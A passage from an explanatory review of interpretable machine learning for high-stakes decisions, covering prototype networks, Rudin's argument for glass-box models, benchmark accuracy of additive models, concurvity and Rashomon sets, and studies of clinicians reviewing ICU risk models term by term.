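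A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin describes one in which a layer at the end of the network picks out typical parts of each class during training, called prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. The network then computes how similar parts of a new image are to these prototypes, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities. An expert can judge whether the resemblance in each matched pair is a good reason for the classification.

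In both designs the last step is faithful, since the concepts or similarities produce the prediction. But a large network still computes them, and the label a person reads may not describe what the network computed.

A concept bottleneck model for chest X-rays might include a concept called "fluid in the lung". Rudin cites a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine. If sicker patients more often get the portable machine, the network that estimates the concepts could raise its "fluid" estimate whenever that word appears. The doctor would see a high value for a sensible medical concept and have no reason to object. The estimates are also decimals, so the second model, which makes predictions from them, can use the difference between 0.83 and 0.87 even if that difference has nothing to do with fluid.

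Developers can test for this by erasing the word from the images and checking whether the estimates change. They can also replace the decimals with a radiologist's yes-or-no answers and retrain the second model. If accuracy then drops sharply, the decimals probably carried information beyond the named concept.

Prototypes have the same weakness. A heat map shows which part of the bird matched, but the match could rest on colour, texture, shape or the blur of the photograph. In the caption to Rudin's example, a clay-colored sparrow, one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" and another "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". Rudin objects to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a black box's prediction, because they don't show what the network does with those parts. The objection also applies to the highlighted part of a prototype match.

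### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use glass-box models, which she calls interpretable, instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which.

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions using features that the model doesn't use. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model included race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

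Opaque models also cause problems in use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know that. It also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. An EBM with 130 features would have the same problem, because it comes from the number of inputs rather than from opacity.

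Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black-box model. COMPAS is weak evidence for this. The three-rule list from CORELS is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison doesn't show that a short list can match a large learned model.

Rudin's other examples are stronger. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results and repair the data led to significant improvements. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked for a black box plus an explanation. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and her team's additive model won a prize.

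One objection to glass-box models is that companies can sell access to a secret model more easily than to a rule that fits on a card. Rudin concedes this and sees no solution except policy. Another is that glass-box models take more skill and time to build, but she considers this effort small compared with the harm of a flawed decision about someone's health or freedom.

A more damaging reply is that whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on what "interpretable" means. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always falls as models become sparser, particularly when they are very small, but deny that it generally falls as models become more interpretable. For tables, however, they usually count sparsity as part of interpretability. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues rivalled a black box's accuracy but has thousands of terms. A doctor who reads only the largest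 terms for a patient gets a partial account, as with a post hoc explanation, but can still check the remaining terms.

The New York example also allows a compromise in which a team uses a readable model to find faults in its data, repairs them and then trains a black box on the corrected data. This would work for faults the team can repair, such as a wrongly coded heart rate, but not for the asthma pattern. That pattern comes from correct records of real treatment, so a black box trained on them could learn it again.

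Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well interpretable methods perform. Both rules depend on how performance is measured. A black box that still contains the asthma pattern will look more accurate on old hospital records than a glass-box model that doctors have corrected.

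### The accuracy gap on tables

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report a much broader test in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 they considered realistic prediction tasks on tables, and ran 16 models on them, including the EBM. They rank the models by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess and based on how often one model beats another. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning ten times out of eleven.

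With each model tuned and several versions of it averaged, the EBM scored 1292, above random forests (1201) and linear models (919) but well below LightGBM, an ensemble of boosted trees (1532), and the best neural network (1569). The 240-point gap between the EBM and LightGBM means the EBM should do better on about one dataset in five. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party copy of a later leaderboard, puts the gap at about 160 points, which means the EBM should do better on between one in four and one in three datasets.

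Elo counts wins and ignores their size. The scores that Erickson and colleagues give for each dataset show that most of the losses are tiny. On the 30 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC of a tuned EBM is a median of 0.002 below that of CatBoost, another ensemble of boosted trees. The EBM is ahead on eight datasets and level on two. On six it is more than 0.01 behind, and in the worst case 0.042. Some examples:

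| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes, 768 people | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.961 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 0.648 | 0.662 | 0.671 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Drivers accepting a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 |
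| Employee access at Amazon | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 |

On a set of home-equity credit records, apparently the FICO contest data, the EBM scores 0.799, CatBoost 0.798 and the best black box 0.801. So Rudin's account of the contest still holds with newer methods.

The loss of accuracy can be larger when the outcome is a quantity. The EBM's typical error is 47% larger than CatBoost's for the noise of an aircraft wing section (1.955 against 1.327) and 26% larger for house prices in Miami. Wing noise presumably depends on several physical quantities acting together, which a sum of terms for single features and pairs of features can't fully represent. The EBM is slightly more accurate than CatBoost for health-insurance costs.

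Black boxes have also improved since Rudin made her case. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that neural networks generally have no advantage on tabular data. In the 2025 results, two neural networks have the highest ratings, and one called TabPFNv2, which was pretrained on other tables, does particularly well on small datasets. It reaches an AUC of 0.979 on the Polish bankruptcy data, where the EBM and CatBoost both reach about 0.96.

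These comparisons probably don't measure what matters most in a hospital. Erickson and colleagues include only tasks for which a random split is appropriate, so shortcuts learned in training also raise test scores. Part of a black box's lead could come from patterns that an expert would remove. Not all the EBMs in the benchmark are readable in practice either, since one dataset has 1,777 columns. The figures show how much accuracy is lost by using an additive form, and a model short enough for a doctor to read in an afternoon may lose more.

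### Images, sound and text

A column in a table, such as age, usually means something by itself. Rudin and colleagues contrast such columns with raw data, in which a single pixel, bit or word is of little use alone, and accept that neural networks have the advantage on raw data. A model that added up one graph per pixel would be inaccurate and unreadable.

They also say that several readable designs for images lose no accuracy, and Rudin describes prototype networks as about as accurate as the networks they came from. But a person can read only the last step of such a network, so these results don't show that a glass-box model can match the accuracy of other models on raw images. To get a fully readable model, people first have to turn the image into a few meaningful measurements. Mitchell and colleagues did this with storm clouds and lost some accuracy.

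## Would another equally accurate model show the experts different graphs?

An expert who reviews an additive model sees one set of graphs, but models with different graphs would often predict just as well, and some would give the expert a different idea of what matters. Before acting on an odd curve, the expert therefore needs to know whether it comes from the patients or from the choice of model.

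### How an effect moves between graphs

A difference between graphs is harmless when it comes only from moving a constant from one term to another, as Hsiao and colleagues did. Centring prevents this by making each graph average zero, so it can't be shifted up or down.

As Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain, centring is not enough when features carry overlapping information. Statisticians speak of concurvity when a function of one feature can be approximated by a sum of functions of the others:

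hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

A modeller could then choose a number Δ, add Δ·hᵢ to the graph of feature i, subtract Δ·hⱼ from the graph of every other feature j, and get almost the same predictions. If every h averages zero, the changed graphs also average zero for any Δ, so centring fixes the graphs' heights but doesn't determine their shapes when there is concurvity.

For example, blood urea nitrogen and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients have raised values of both and the other half have normal values of both. These three models then make identical predictions:

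| Model | Urea graph (raised / normal) | Creatinine graph (raised / normal) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0 / 0 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| B | +0.25 / −0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| C | +1.0 / −1.0 | −0.5 / +0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 |

In model C, raised creatinine appears to lower the risk. A doctor might suspect confounding by treatment, although treatment did not cause this pattern. In real records a few patients have only one raised value, and the three models predict different risks for them, so the shapes of both graphs depend heavily on those few people. An EBM tends towards model B because it learns in small steps and rotates through the features. This makes its graphs more stable, but the data would support model A just as well.

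Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with a known formula:

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

They made X₅ almost equal to X₃², so X₃⁶ can stand in for X₅³. Then they trained neural additive models on different sets of features, five times each:

| Features | Test error (± standard deviation over runs) |
| --- | --- |
| All seven | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
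| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

The noise alone produces an error of 0.5, so all of these models are close to the best possible. The last model has a graph for X₃, which isn't in the formula, and none for X₅, which is. Its error is 0.011 higher than that of the model with the right features, about as much as the error varies from run to run. With ideal training, the swap would raise the error by only about 0.0025.

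One partial remedy is to penalise correlation between the shape functions during training, as *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes. If no two functions are correlated, concurvity can't occur, though a stronger penalty reduces accuracy somewhat. Zhang and colleagues object that when two features are identical, the penalised model has to rely on an arbitrary one of them. They also tried the penalty on two strongly correlated features that interact. The functions became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so it remained hard to tell what either feature contributed.

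### What some algorithms smooth away

The graphs also depend on the training algorithm. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained nine kinds of GAM on ten datasets. On data from 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, a spline model showed a strong effect of race on predicted reoffending. A greedy version of the EBM, which always takes the step that most improves the fit, showed none. The two models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745 that each varied by more than 0.01 between runs.

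A greedy model can hide such an effect because it puts nearly all the weight on a few strong features, some of which may be correlated with race. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer algorithms that spread the weight, so that a reviewer can see and investigate a possible bias. They also say that greedy models do worse for small groups, but the evidence for this in the Florida data is weak. The greedy model's loss was 6% higher than the standard EBM's for the 31 Asian defendants and 2% lower for the 11 Native Americans.

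On intensive-care records from the MIMIC-II collection, some algorithms missed patterns that a reviewer would want to see. For the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function that Chen and colleagues also examined, risk again dropped sharply at 332, the average used to fill in missing values. The spline could not bend sharply enough to follow this drop, so its curve was distorted from about 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of real patients in that range. Smoothing therefore hid the fault from anyone reading the graph and extended the error to more patients.

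Systolic blood pressure had dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think these are values at which doctors start more aggressive treatment. Only the tree-based models showed them:

| Algorithm | Average AUC | Drop at the filled-in P/F value | Blood-pressure dips | Worst-case fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBM | 0.866 | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| XGBoost with one-cut trees | 0.866 | Yes | Yes | 52 |
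| FLAM, which penalises jumps | 0.864 | Yes | No | 54 |
| Splines | 0.865 | No | No | 35 |

The last column measures what Chang and colleagues call data fidelity, which is how closely the graphs match the true patterns in the data. Every graph is faithful to its own model, but it may not match the data. Nobody knows the true patterns in real records, so the researchers created data with known patterns. They trained a model on real patients' records and used it to generate new outcomes for the same patients, so that model's graphs showed the true patterns in the new data. Then they trained every algorithm on the new outcomes and measured how far its graphs were from the true ones. The scores run from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best. An algorithm does well on outcomes from a model of its own kind, so they used five kinds of generating model and counted only each algorithm's lowest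 score.

They also estimated fidelity on the real outcomes by training each algorithm five times on random halves of the training data and averaging the predictions. Any error left in the average comes from noise or from patterns that the algorithm consistently gets wrong. Among the most accurate algorithms, XGBoost's averaged predictions had the least error, although its individual models varied more.

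With artificial outcomes, the tree-based models showed an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175 even when the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline. The dips at those values in the real data are therefore weaker evidence of treatment effects than they look.

Chang and colleagues add up each model's ranks on six criteria and place the EBM first, just ahead of XGBoost. One criterion is spreading weight over many features, which the EBM does by design. If that criterion were dropped, XGBoost would be clearly ahead. Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, is a co-author of the paper. Splines rank poorly with or without that criterion, which matters because most published studies that look for patterns with a GAM use splines and try no other algorithm.

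### Five readings of the age graph

In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, being under 50 lowers the log odds of death by 0.27. Age's contribution reaches zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. The curve has small jumps at 67 and 86, and the risk seems to fall above 100. A spline model of the same data shows only a general rise with age. Caruana and colleagues give five possible sources for such details.

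The drop in risk above age 100 is most likely due to overfitting. Very few patients were over 95, and the error bars there are wide enough that the risk could be constant. Another possible explanation, which the researchers mention, is that some people reach 100 because they are unusually hardy. The jump at 86 may also be an accident of the sample, since the error bars are wider there than at 67. Training on other patients would help show whether it is.

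Age may also act as a proxy for another feature in the model. Older patients have more illnesses and more often come from nursing homes, and the model has separate terms for both. Removing those terms and retraining the model would change the age graph, because the age term would then capture part of their effect.

A jump can also come from an interaction that the model leaves out. The model has only ten pair terms, so if the effect of age depends on a feature it isn't paired with, the age graph shows an average over patients whom age affects differently.

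An unrecorded factor may change with age. For example, the 46 features don't include whether a patient had asked not to be resuscitated. If such requests became common among patients in their mid-eighties, the model could only attribute the extra deaths to age or to other features correlated with age.

Finally, the jump may reflect a real change at that age. Caruana and colleagues suggest that many patients had retired at around 65, which could have changed their activity, their insurance and how soon they saw a doctor. The error bars near 67 are fairly narrow, which supports a real jump, but the jump comes about two years later than this explanation would suggest. For the jump at 86, they suggest that doctors may treat people over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it.

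Data from new patients at the same hospitals would help rule out only overfitting, because a jump with any of the other four causes would probably appear again.

### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, which can change the shape of the graphs. In a hypothetical example, untreated risk rises steadily with a blood value and reaches 15% at a value of 5, where doctors begin a treatment that lowers it to 8%. A model of these patients will show risk climbing to 15% and then dropping suddenly. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the graph will show a hump instead of a sudden drop. Either way, patients just below the threshold might have benefited from the treatment.

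For *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues built a program that looks for cliffs and humps in an EBM's graphs. It replaces each step in a graph with a straight line between the neighbouring points and compares how probable the observed outcomes are under each. To find humps, it looks for places where a rising curve starts to fall.

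In the pneumonia data, the researchers found that risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure drops below 80, and that it falls when creatinine is above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure. They then compared three sets of intensive-care records that one hospital collected over three decades. The oldest set had jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 that later faded, while a jump at 80 appeared in all three sets.

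Lengerich and colleagues searched with tree-based models, the kind that drew jumps on a smooth curve in Chang and colleagues' test. They chose trees because trees can represent jumps, and they acknowledge that some of the jumps may come from sparse data. Their case is stronger where they can compare a graph with treatment records. The risk associated with blood sodium rose above 145 mEq/L but fell again from 150, and doctors also gave more water and electrolytes at these high levels. Above 155, the risk was lower than at 145. The treatment records match the creatinine graph less well. Doctors used continuous dialysis much more often once creatinine reached 3 mg/dL, and more often again from 6, but in the newest records the risk was highest between 3 and 5.

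The creatinine graph also shows why a predictive reading differs from a causal one. Among patients treated in these hospitals, those with creatinine above 5 died less often than the rest of their records would suggest, but this doesn't mean that high creatinine protects people. Lengerich and colleagues warn that a program using such a model to set treatment targets might withhold treatment to keep creatinine high, or even try to raise it.

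A causal reading of a graph can be wrong even when no treatment effect is involved. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, X₃ influences the outcome only through X₅ and X₆, so changing X₃ while holding those two fixed would not change the outcome. Yet the third model predicts well, and its graph for X₃ slopes. A reader would need to know how the data were generated to recognize this.

### Looking at all the good models

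In a 2001 article, the statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity of good models after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, was one of the article's commenters. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes Hoadley's finding that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on the test sample. According to *VAR* (2025), theoretical work has since shown that noisy data lead to many models that perform almost equally well, and that some such models are inevitable with a finite dataset.

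The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given class whose loss is below a chosen limit θ:

R(θ) = { ω : L(ω) ≤ θ }

Here ω lists the heights of all the steps in a model's graphs. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to approximate the set of GAMs whose loss L is within a limit θ. The loss combines prediction error with penalties for tall steps and for many steps. In most of the paper's experiments, θ is 1% above the lowest loss, L(ω*). Researchers can choose a different limit, and a higher one allows more varied graphs.

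Near the best model ω*, the loss rises roughly like the sides of a bowl, so the good models fill something close to an ellipsoid:

½ (ω − ω*)ᵀ H (ω − ω*) ≤ θ − L(ω*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Where two features carry the same information, as urea and creatinine did in the invented example, raising one graph while lowering the other barely changes the loss, so the ellipsoid is long in that direction. The program starts from this shape and adjusts it to cover as much of the true set as possible while including few bad models. This takes 5 to 18 minutes for one choice of steps. The program can then get the ellipsoid for a simpler model, with some neighbouring steps merged, in less than a millisecond.

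A reviewer can use the ellipsoid to find out how much a feature's importance varies among good models. On a diabetes dataset, glucose mattered a great deal even in the good model that relied on it least. A reviewer can also ask for a graph of a certain shape. The blood-pressure graph for the same data had a jump at about 60, and the program found a steadily falling version in 0.04 seconds. Two other requested graphs, both without the jump, fell outside the set of good models, so the program returned the nearest good models, which still had a small jump.

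To check how often an odd detail recurs, Zhong and colleagues also drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid for MIMIC-II. Risk dropped suddenly at a P/F ratio of about 330 in 7,012 of them and jumped up at the same point in some of the others. The step contained only 0.012% of the patients, or about three people if the dataset was the same size as Chang and colleagues'. Chang and colleagues attributed the drop to a large group of patients whose missing values had been replaced with the average, which can't explain a step that small. Zhong and colleagues may have examined a narrow gap beside that group.

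A count like this can show that the data hardly constrain a detail, so an expert can reject it with almost no loss of accuracy, but it can't show that a stable pattern is safe to use. Lengerich and colleagues estimate that asthma lowers the odds of death by 20% in the pneumonia data, and report that this kind of effect doesn't depend on the type of model. Most models in the Rashomon set would therefore contain it, and a model in which asthma raises the risk would probably lie outside the set. If a doctor asked for that correction, a program that returns the nearest model in the set would undo part of it.

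### The reviewing time

At a minute per graph, an expert would need about an hour to read the 56 terms of the pneumonia model. Twenty alternative models would take nearly 19 hours, and 10,000 would be too many to read. Zhong and colleagues ask how anyone could comprehend so many models, and suggest an interactive display.

Several groups have built such displays. TimberTrek, which *VAR* describes, arranges good decision trees in rings around a common centre. A dashboard in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) lists the models in the set, shows how far their predictions differ for each case and marks the three most important features of every model. These summaries are quick to read, but they leave out the curves in which a doctor might notice something absurd. Drawing the range of each graph as a shaded band would keep the curves, but it would hide that a model with a high curve for urea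 has a low one for creatinine.

But teams also lose time when they work with one model at a time. An expert objects to a graph, the modeller retrains, and the new model has a different problem. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) calls this the interaction bottleneck. A precomputed set of models shortens each round to a fraction of a second. However, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) write in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that computing such a set still takes immense memory and run time, even for short decision trees. Their approximation is orders of magnitude faster and regularly recovers almost the whole set.

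More choice doesn't necessarily improve understanding. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained EBMs with 92 different settings to predict bicycle rentals, all with comparable accuracy. They asked 108 people to play the manager of a rental company, and for some of them a program adapted the model to the individual user. These users ended up with different models, but their insights were not significantly better than the control group's. The participants were not reviewing a model for faults, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether doctors would catch more errors, but it is a reason to test that before asking specialists to read several models instead of one.

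## What do experts find when they review a model term by term?

Few published studies record experts reviewing a whole model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) cite a survey of 42 studies that applied explainable AI to health records, only three of which reported that human experts had confirmed the results. Hegselmann and colleagues organised such a review at University Hospital Münster in Germany and recorded what the reviewers objected to, what they removed and what they found difficult.

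### The Münster review

The Münster model is an EBM that predicts whether patients will die or return to intensive or intermediate care within three days of leaving intensive care for an ordinary ward. The researchers trained and tested it on 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, and one of these outcomes followed 891 of them (5.7%). A reliable warning could help doctors decide whom to keep in intensive care longer.

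An EBM can't take in a series of measurements over time, so the researchers summarised each series by its median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend over three time windows. These summaries and other data gave 1,423 features. To keep the review short enough, a program selected the most important functions, which were 80 graphs of single features and 5 heat maps of pairs.

Three people reviewed the 85 functions together: a senior physician from the intensive-care wards, a senior physician in charge of the department's data infrastructure, and the model's developer. For each function, they first agreed on what it showed, then checked it for four kinds of problem they had chosen beforehand, and then decided whether any problem was serious enough to remove the function. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per function.

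They found at least one problem in 33 functions, removed 18 of those and kept the other 15. Some functions had more than one problem, so the columns below add up to more than that:

| Problem | Functions | Removed | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduces inequalities in health care | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artifact of how the data came about | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 | 7 |
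| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 | 7 |

The team kept more than half of the functions that contradicted medical knowledge. They removed a function only if a problem was clearly present and affected a range of values that included many patients. This rule keeps reviewers from discarding a useful graph because of a wiggle based on a few patients, but it also leaves in faults that affect a small group. The team removed whole functions instead of redrawing the faulty part, so a local problem justified removal only if it outweighed the rest of the graph. The graph for age stayed in the model even though nobody could explain its peak at 60.

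The count of zero for inequalities is weak evidence that the model treats people fairly. Sex was among the available features, but the selection program dropped it before the reviewers saw the model, so they had no graph for sex to review. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that automatic selection may have removed important confounders in the same way.

Hegselmann and colleagues describe two graphs as excluded in a figure caption, but don't mark either as excluded in their full list of functions. One graph showed a raised risk when hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, was between about 25% and 28.5%, and a lower risk on both sides of that range. This contradicts medical knowledge, because risk should rise as hematocrit falls. The other graph, for how much a patient's carbon dioxide level varied over a day, had two separate ranges of raised risk that the team could not interpret.

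### The clotting test

The clearest fault the team found involved partial thromboplastin time (PTT), a laboratory test of how many seconds a blood sample takes to clot. Five of the 80 graphs used PTT. Three used its highest value over one, three or seven days, and two used its lowest value over three or seven days. The five graphs together made up about 6% of the model's total importance.

In the graph for the highest PTT value over three days, patients between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds had a lower risk of coming back. This dip was an artifact of how the hospital used to measure PTT in patients who had undergone heart surgery. The reviewers also had histograms of how many patients had each value, and from these they recognised that the hospital had been measuring PTT differently since 2019. A doctor who saw only the risk curve could have found a medical reason for the dip, for example that staff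 watch patients on blood thinners closely.

Presumably the old procedure often gave these patients values in that range, and they tended to do well, so the model learned to associate the range with lower risk. Under the new procedure, a value of 100 seconds would come from a different kind of patient, but the model would still lower that patient's predicted risk. The team removed all five functions.

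According to Hegselmann and colleagues, nobody had raised the problem before the review. Finding it required knowledge of one hospital's laboratory, which an equally good doctor from another city would probably not have had. This is a good reason to include someone in the review who knows how the data were collected, as the Münster team did.

### Did the review improve accuracy?

Hegselmann and colleagues write that the inspection improved performance on held-out data, which they take as a sign that the model generalises better. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who return, and recall is the share of returning patients who are flagged. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC equal to the share of patients who return, about 0.06 here. The final model's PR-AUC is 0.119. If a hospital set the threshold to flag half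 of the returning patients, about one warning in nine would be right.

The scores at each stage, with their standard deviations over five training samples, were:

| Model | Functions | PR-AUC | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All single features | 1,423 | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| Selected single features | 80 | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| The same plus five pairs | 85 | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.01 |
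| After the review | 67 | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

The model had a higher PR-AUC and AUC with the 67 functions that the team kept than with the 85 that it reviewed. But the reviewers removed all five pairs that the researchers had added, and this could account for the whole improvement. Before the pairs were added, the model had a PR-AUC of 0.130 and an AUC of 0.681. Removing the other 13 functions seems to have lowered these scores to 0.119 and 0.680.

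In their results, Hegselmann and colleagues state the claim differently, writing that inspection lowered the PR-AUC and raised the AUC compared with a model trained on all single-feature functions. This is true only of the comparison with the 1,423-function model, and most of that difference comes from the automatic selection.

The reviewers had removed the pairs because they couldn't interpret them. The pairs were the five most important functions in the model, with about 14% of the total importance, but the scores suggest that they were mostly overfitting. The researchers didn't need a review to discover this, because they had already measured the model with and without the pairs.

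The differences are also small compared with the spread. The held-out patients came from the end of the study period, apparently 2019, so removing the PTT functions should have helped there if it helped anywhere. But if readmissions were distributed evenly over the years, only about 60 of the held-out patients were readmitted or died, too few to reveal a small gain. The fairest conclusion is that the reviewers removed 13 single-feature graphs from the model, which carried another 14% of the importance, without measurably worsening its performance.

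The reviewed model did about as well as an ensemble of boosted trees with all 1,423 features, which scored 0.123 and 0.665. The two methods again performed similarly on MIMIC-IV, a database from a hospital in Boston. The researchers retrained both for that comparison, which produced new graphs, so the result shows that the chosen features are useful elsewhere but doesn't test the graphs the team had approved.

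### How far reviewers trust their own judgement

The reviewers' main difficulty was deciding how serious a problem had to be to matter, because most functions had at least a slight one. They also found it unnatural to judge one measurement at a time, since doctors normally combine many measurements with a patient's whole history. Trends and spreads were harder to judge than ordinary values. Heat maps were the hardest, because doctors rarely think about a combination such as age and the three-day variation in the blood's acid-base balance. The team could read the map but couldn't tell what it meant for patients.

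More worryingly, the reviewers noticed that they tended to construct explanations for a function without clear evidence. They also noticed that when a graph was hard to interpret, they tended to trust that the algorithm had found something useful, which made it harder to justify removing the graph. This may partly explain why 7 of the 17 functions they could not interpret stayed in the model.

Hegselmann and colleagues expect that different reviewers would often disagree, but they couldn't measure this because they had only one team, which reached its decisions by discussion. Some of the same researchers had earlier asked doctors to judge graphs individually in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020). They trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care and picked eight of its functions,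 half of which went against medical knowledge. Twelve doctors watched a ten-minute introduction and then answered questions about each function.

Some questions tested whether the doctors could read the graph, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They answered 83% of these correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so 83% is about the score of someone who knows two thirds of the answers and guesses the rest. Yet when the doctors were asked how certain they were that they understood a function, their median answer was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels.

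The doctors disagreed about which functions contradicted medical knowledge and which to exclude. The researchers had expected this, because the question, which any review has to answer, leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Another team in Münster would probably have removed a different set of functions, although anyone who knew about the change in the PTT test would have had a strong reason to remove those five.

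### Asking clinicians before they see the data

Reviewers can't explain away a pattern they haven't seen, so Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate risks first, then compared the estimates with the data (*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, 2019).

The researchers used 24,508 intensive-care cases from MIMIC-II. A program called RuleFit trained an ensemble of boosted trees to predict death in hospital and turned every path through the trees into a rule, such as "over 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". It then fitted a logistic regression that gave all but 126 of the rules a weight of zero. For each remaining rule, fifteen clinicians saw a description of the patients who matched it next to a description of all patients, and rated the matching group's risk on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They took 41 minutes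 on average, or about 20 seconds per rule.

Gennatas and colleagues ranked the 126 rules twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate, and took the difference:

difference = rank in the data − rank by the clinicians

A large negative difference means patients did much better than the clinicians expected. The asthma rule would probably have had such a difference, since doctors would rank asthmatics high for risk but they ranked low in the pneumonia records.

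One rule, with a difference of −43, described patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a person responds, but fairly good oxygen and kidney values. Many of these patients had a breathing tube, so staff couldn't assess their responses, and the database had given them the lowest possible score. The database's maintainers confirmed this. The model had therefore grouped patients who couldn't be tested with patients in a deep coma. Among patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the intubated patients.

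Another disagreement concerned the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function in which Chen and colleagues found a dip at the average value. The clinicians expected patients with a high ratio to do well, but many of them died. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of them without a breathing tube, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. One disputed rule applied only above 336.7, so it excluded every patient with a filled-in value, and about 60% of the patients it covered had a breathing tube. Among them, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model was using a high ratio as a sign of a breathing tube, which was not among its inputs. Caruana and Sarah Tan had already told Gennatas and colleagues about the filled-in values, so the clinicians' ratings did not uncover them independently.

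The clinicians were sometimes wrong too. They overestimated the risk for people around 80 whose other values were good, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the data or the doctors are wrong.

Gennatas and colleagues then removed the most disputed rules. The model performed worse on held-out patients from the same records, but better on a later version of the database, in which the maintainers had recoded the same patients' values, and on new patients from the following four years. Removing too many rules was harmful, and performance fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules were left. When the researchers trained and tested the model on the later version of the database, the clinicians' ratings brought no benefit.

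This supports the argument that an ordinary held-out test favours patterns that experts would reject, though the evidence comes from one hospital. The same problem affects a gentler version of the method, which keeps disputed rules but makes it costly for the model to give them weight. Its penalty is

λ · Σₖ (|differenceₖ| / SDₖ) · |cₖ|

where cₖ is the weight of rule k and SDₖ is how much the clinicians' ratings of that rule varied. A rule costs more if the clinicians disagree with the data and less if they disagree with each other. Someone has to choose λ, and at λ = 0 the clinicians have no influence. Gennatas and colleagues point out that if a program chooses λ by testing on data of the same kind, it will choose 0, provided there are enough cases. They recommend choosing it on data from another institution.

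The fifteen clinicians spent 41 minutes each, about ten hours in total, compared with twelve hours for the three reviewers in Münster. The clinicians could not make up explanations for what the data showed, because they hadn't seen it. But the method finds only patterns that contradict their expectations, so an error that looks plausible to them stays in the model.

### Language models as reviewers

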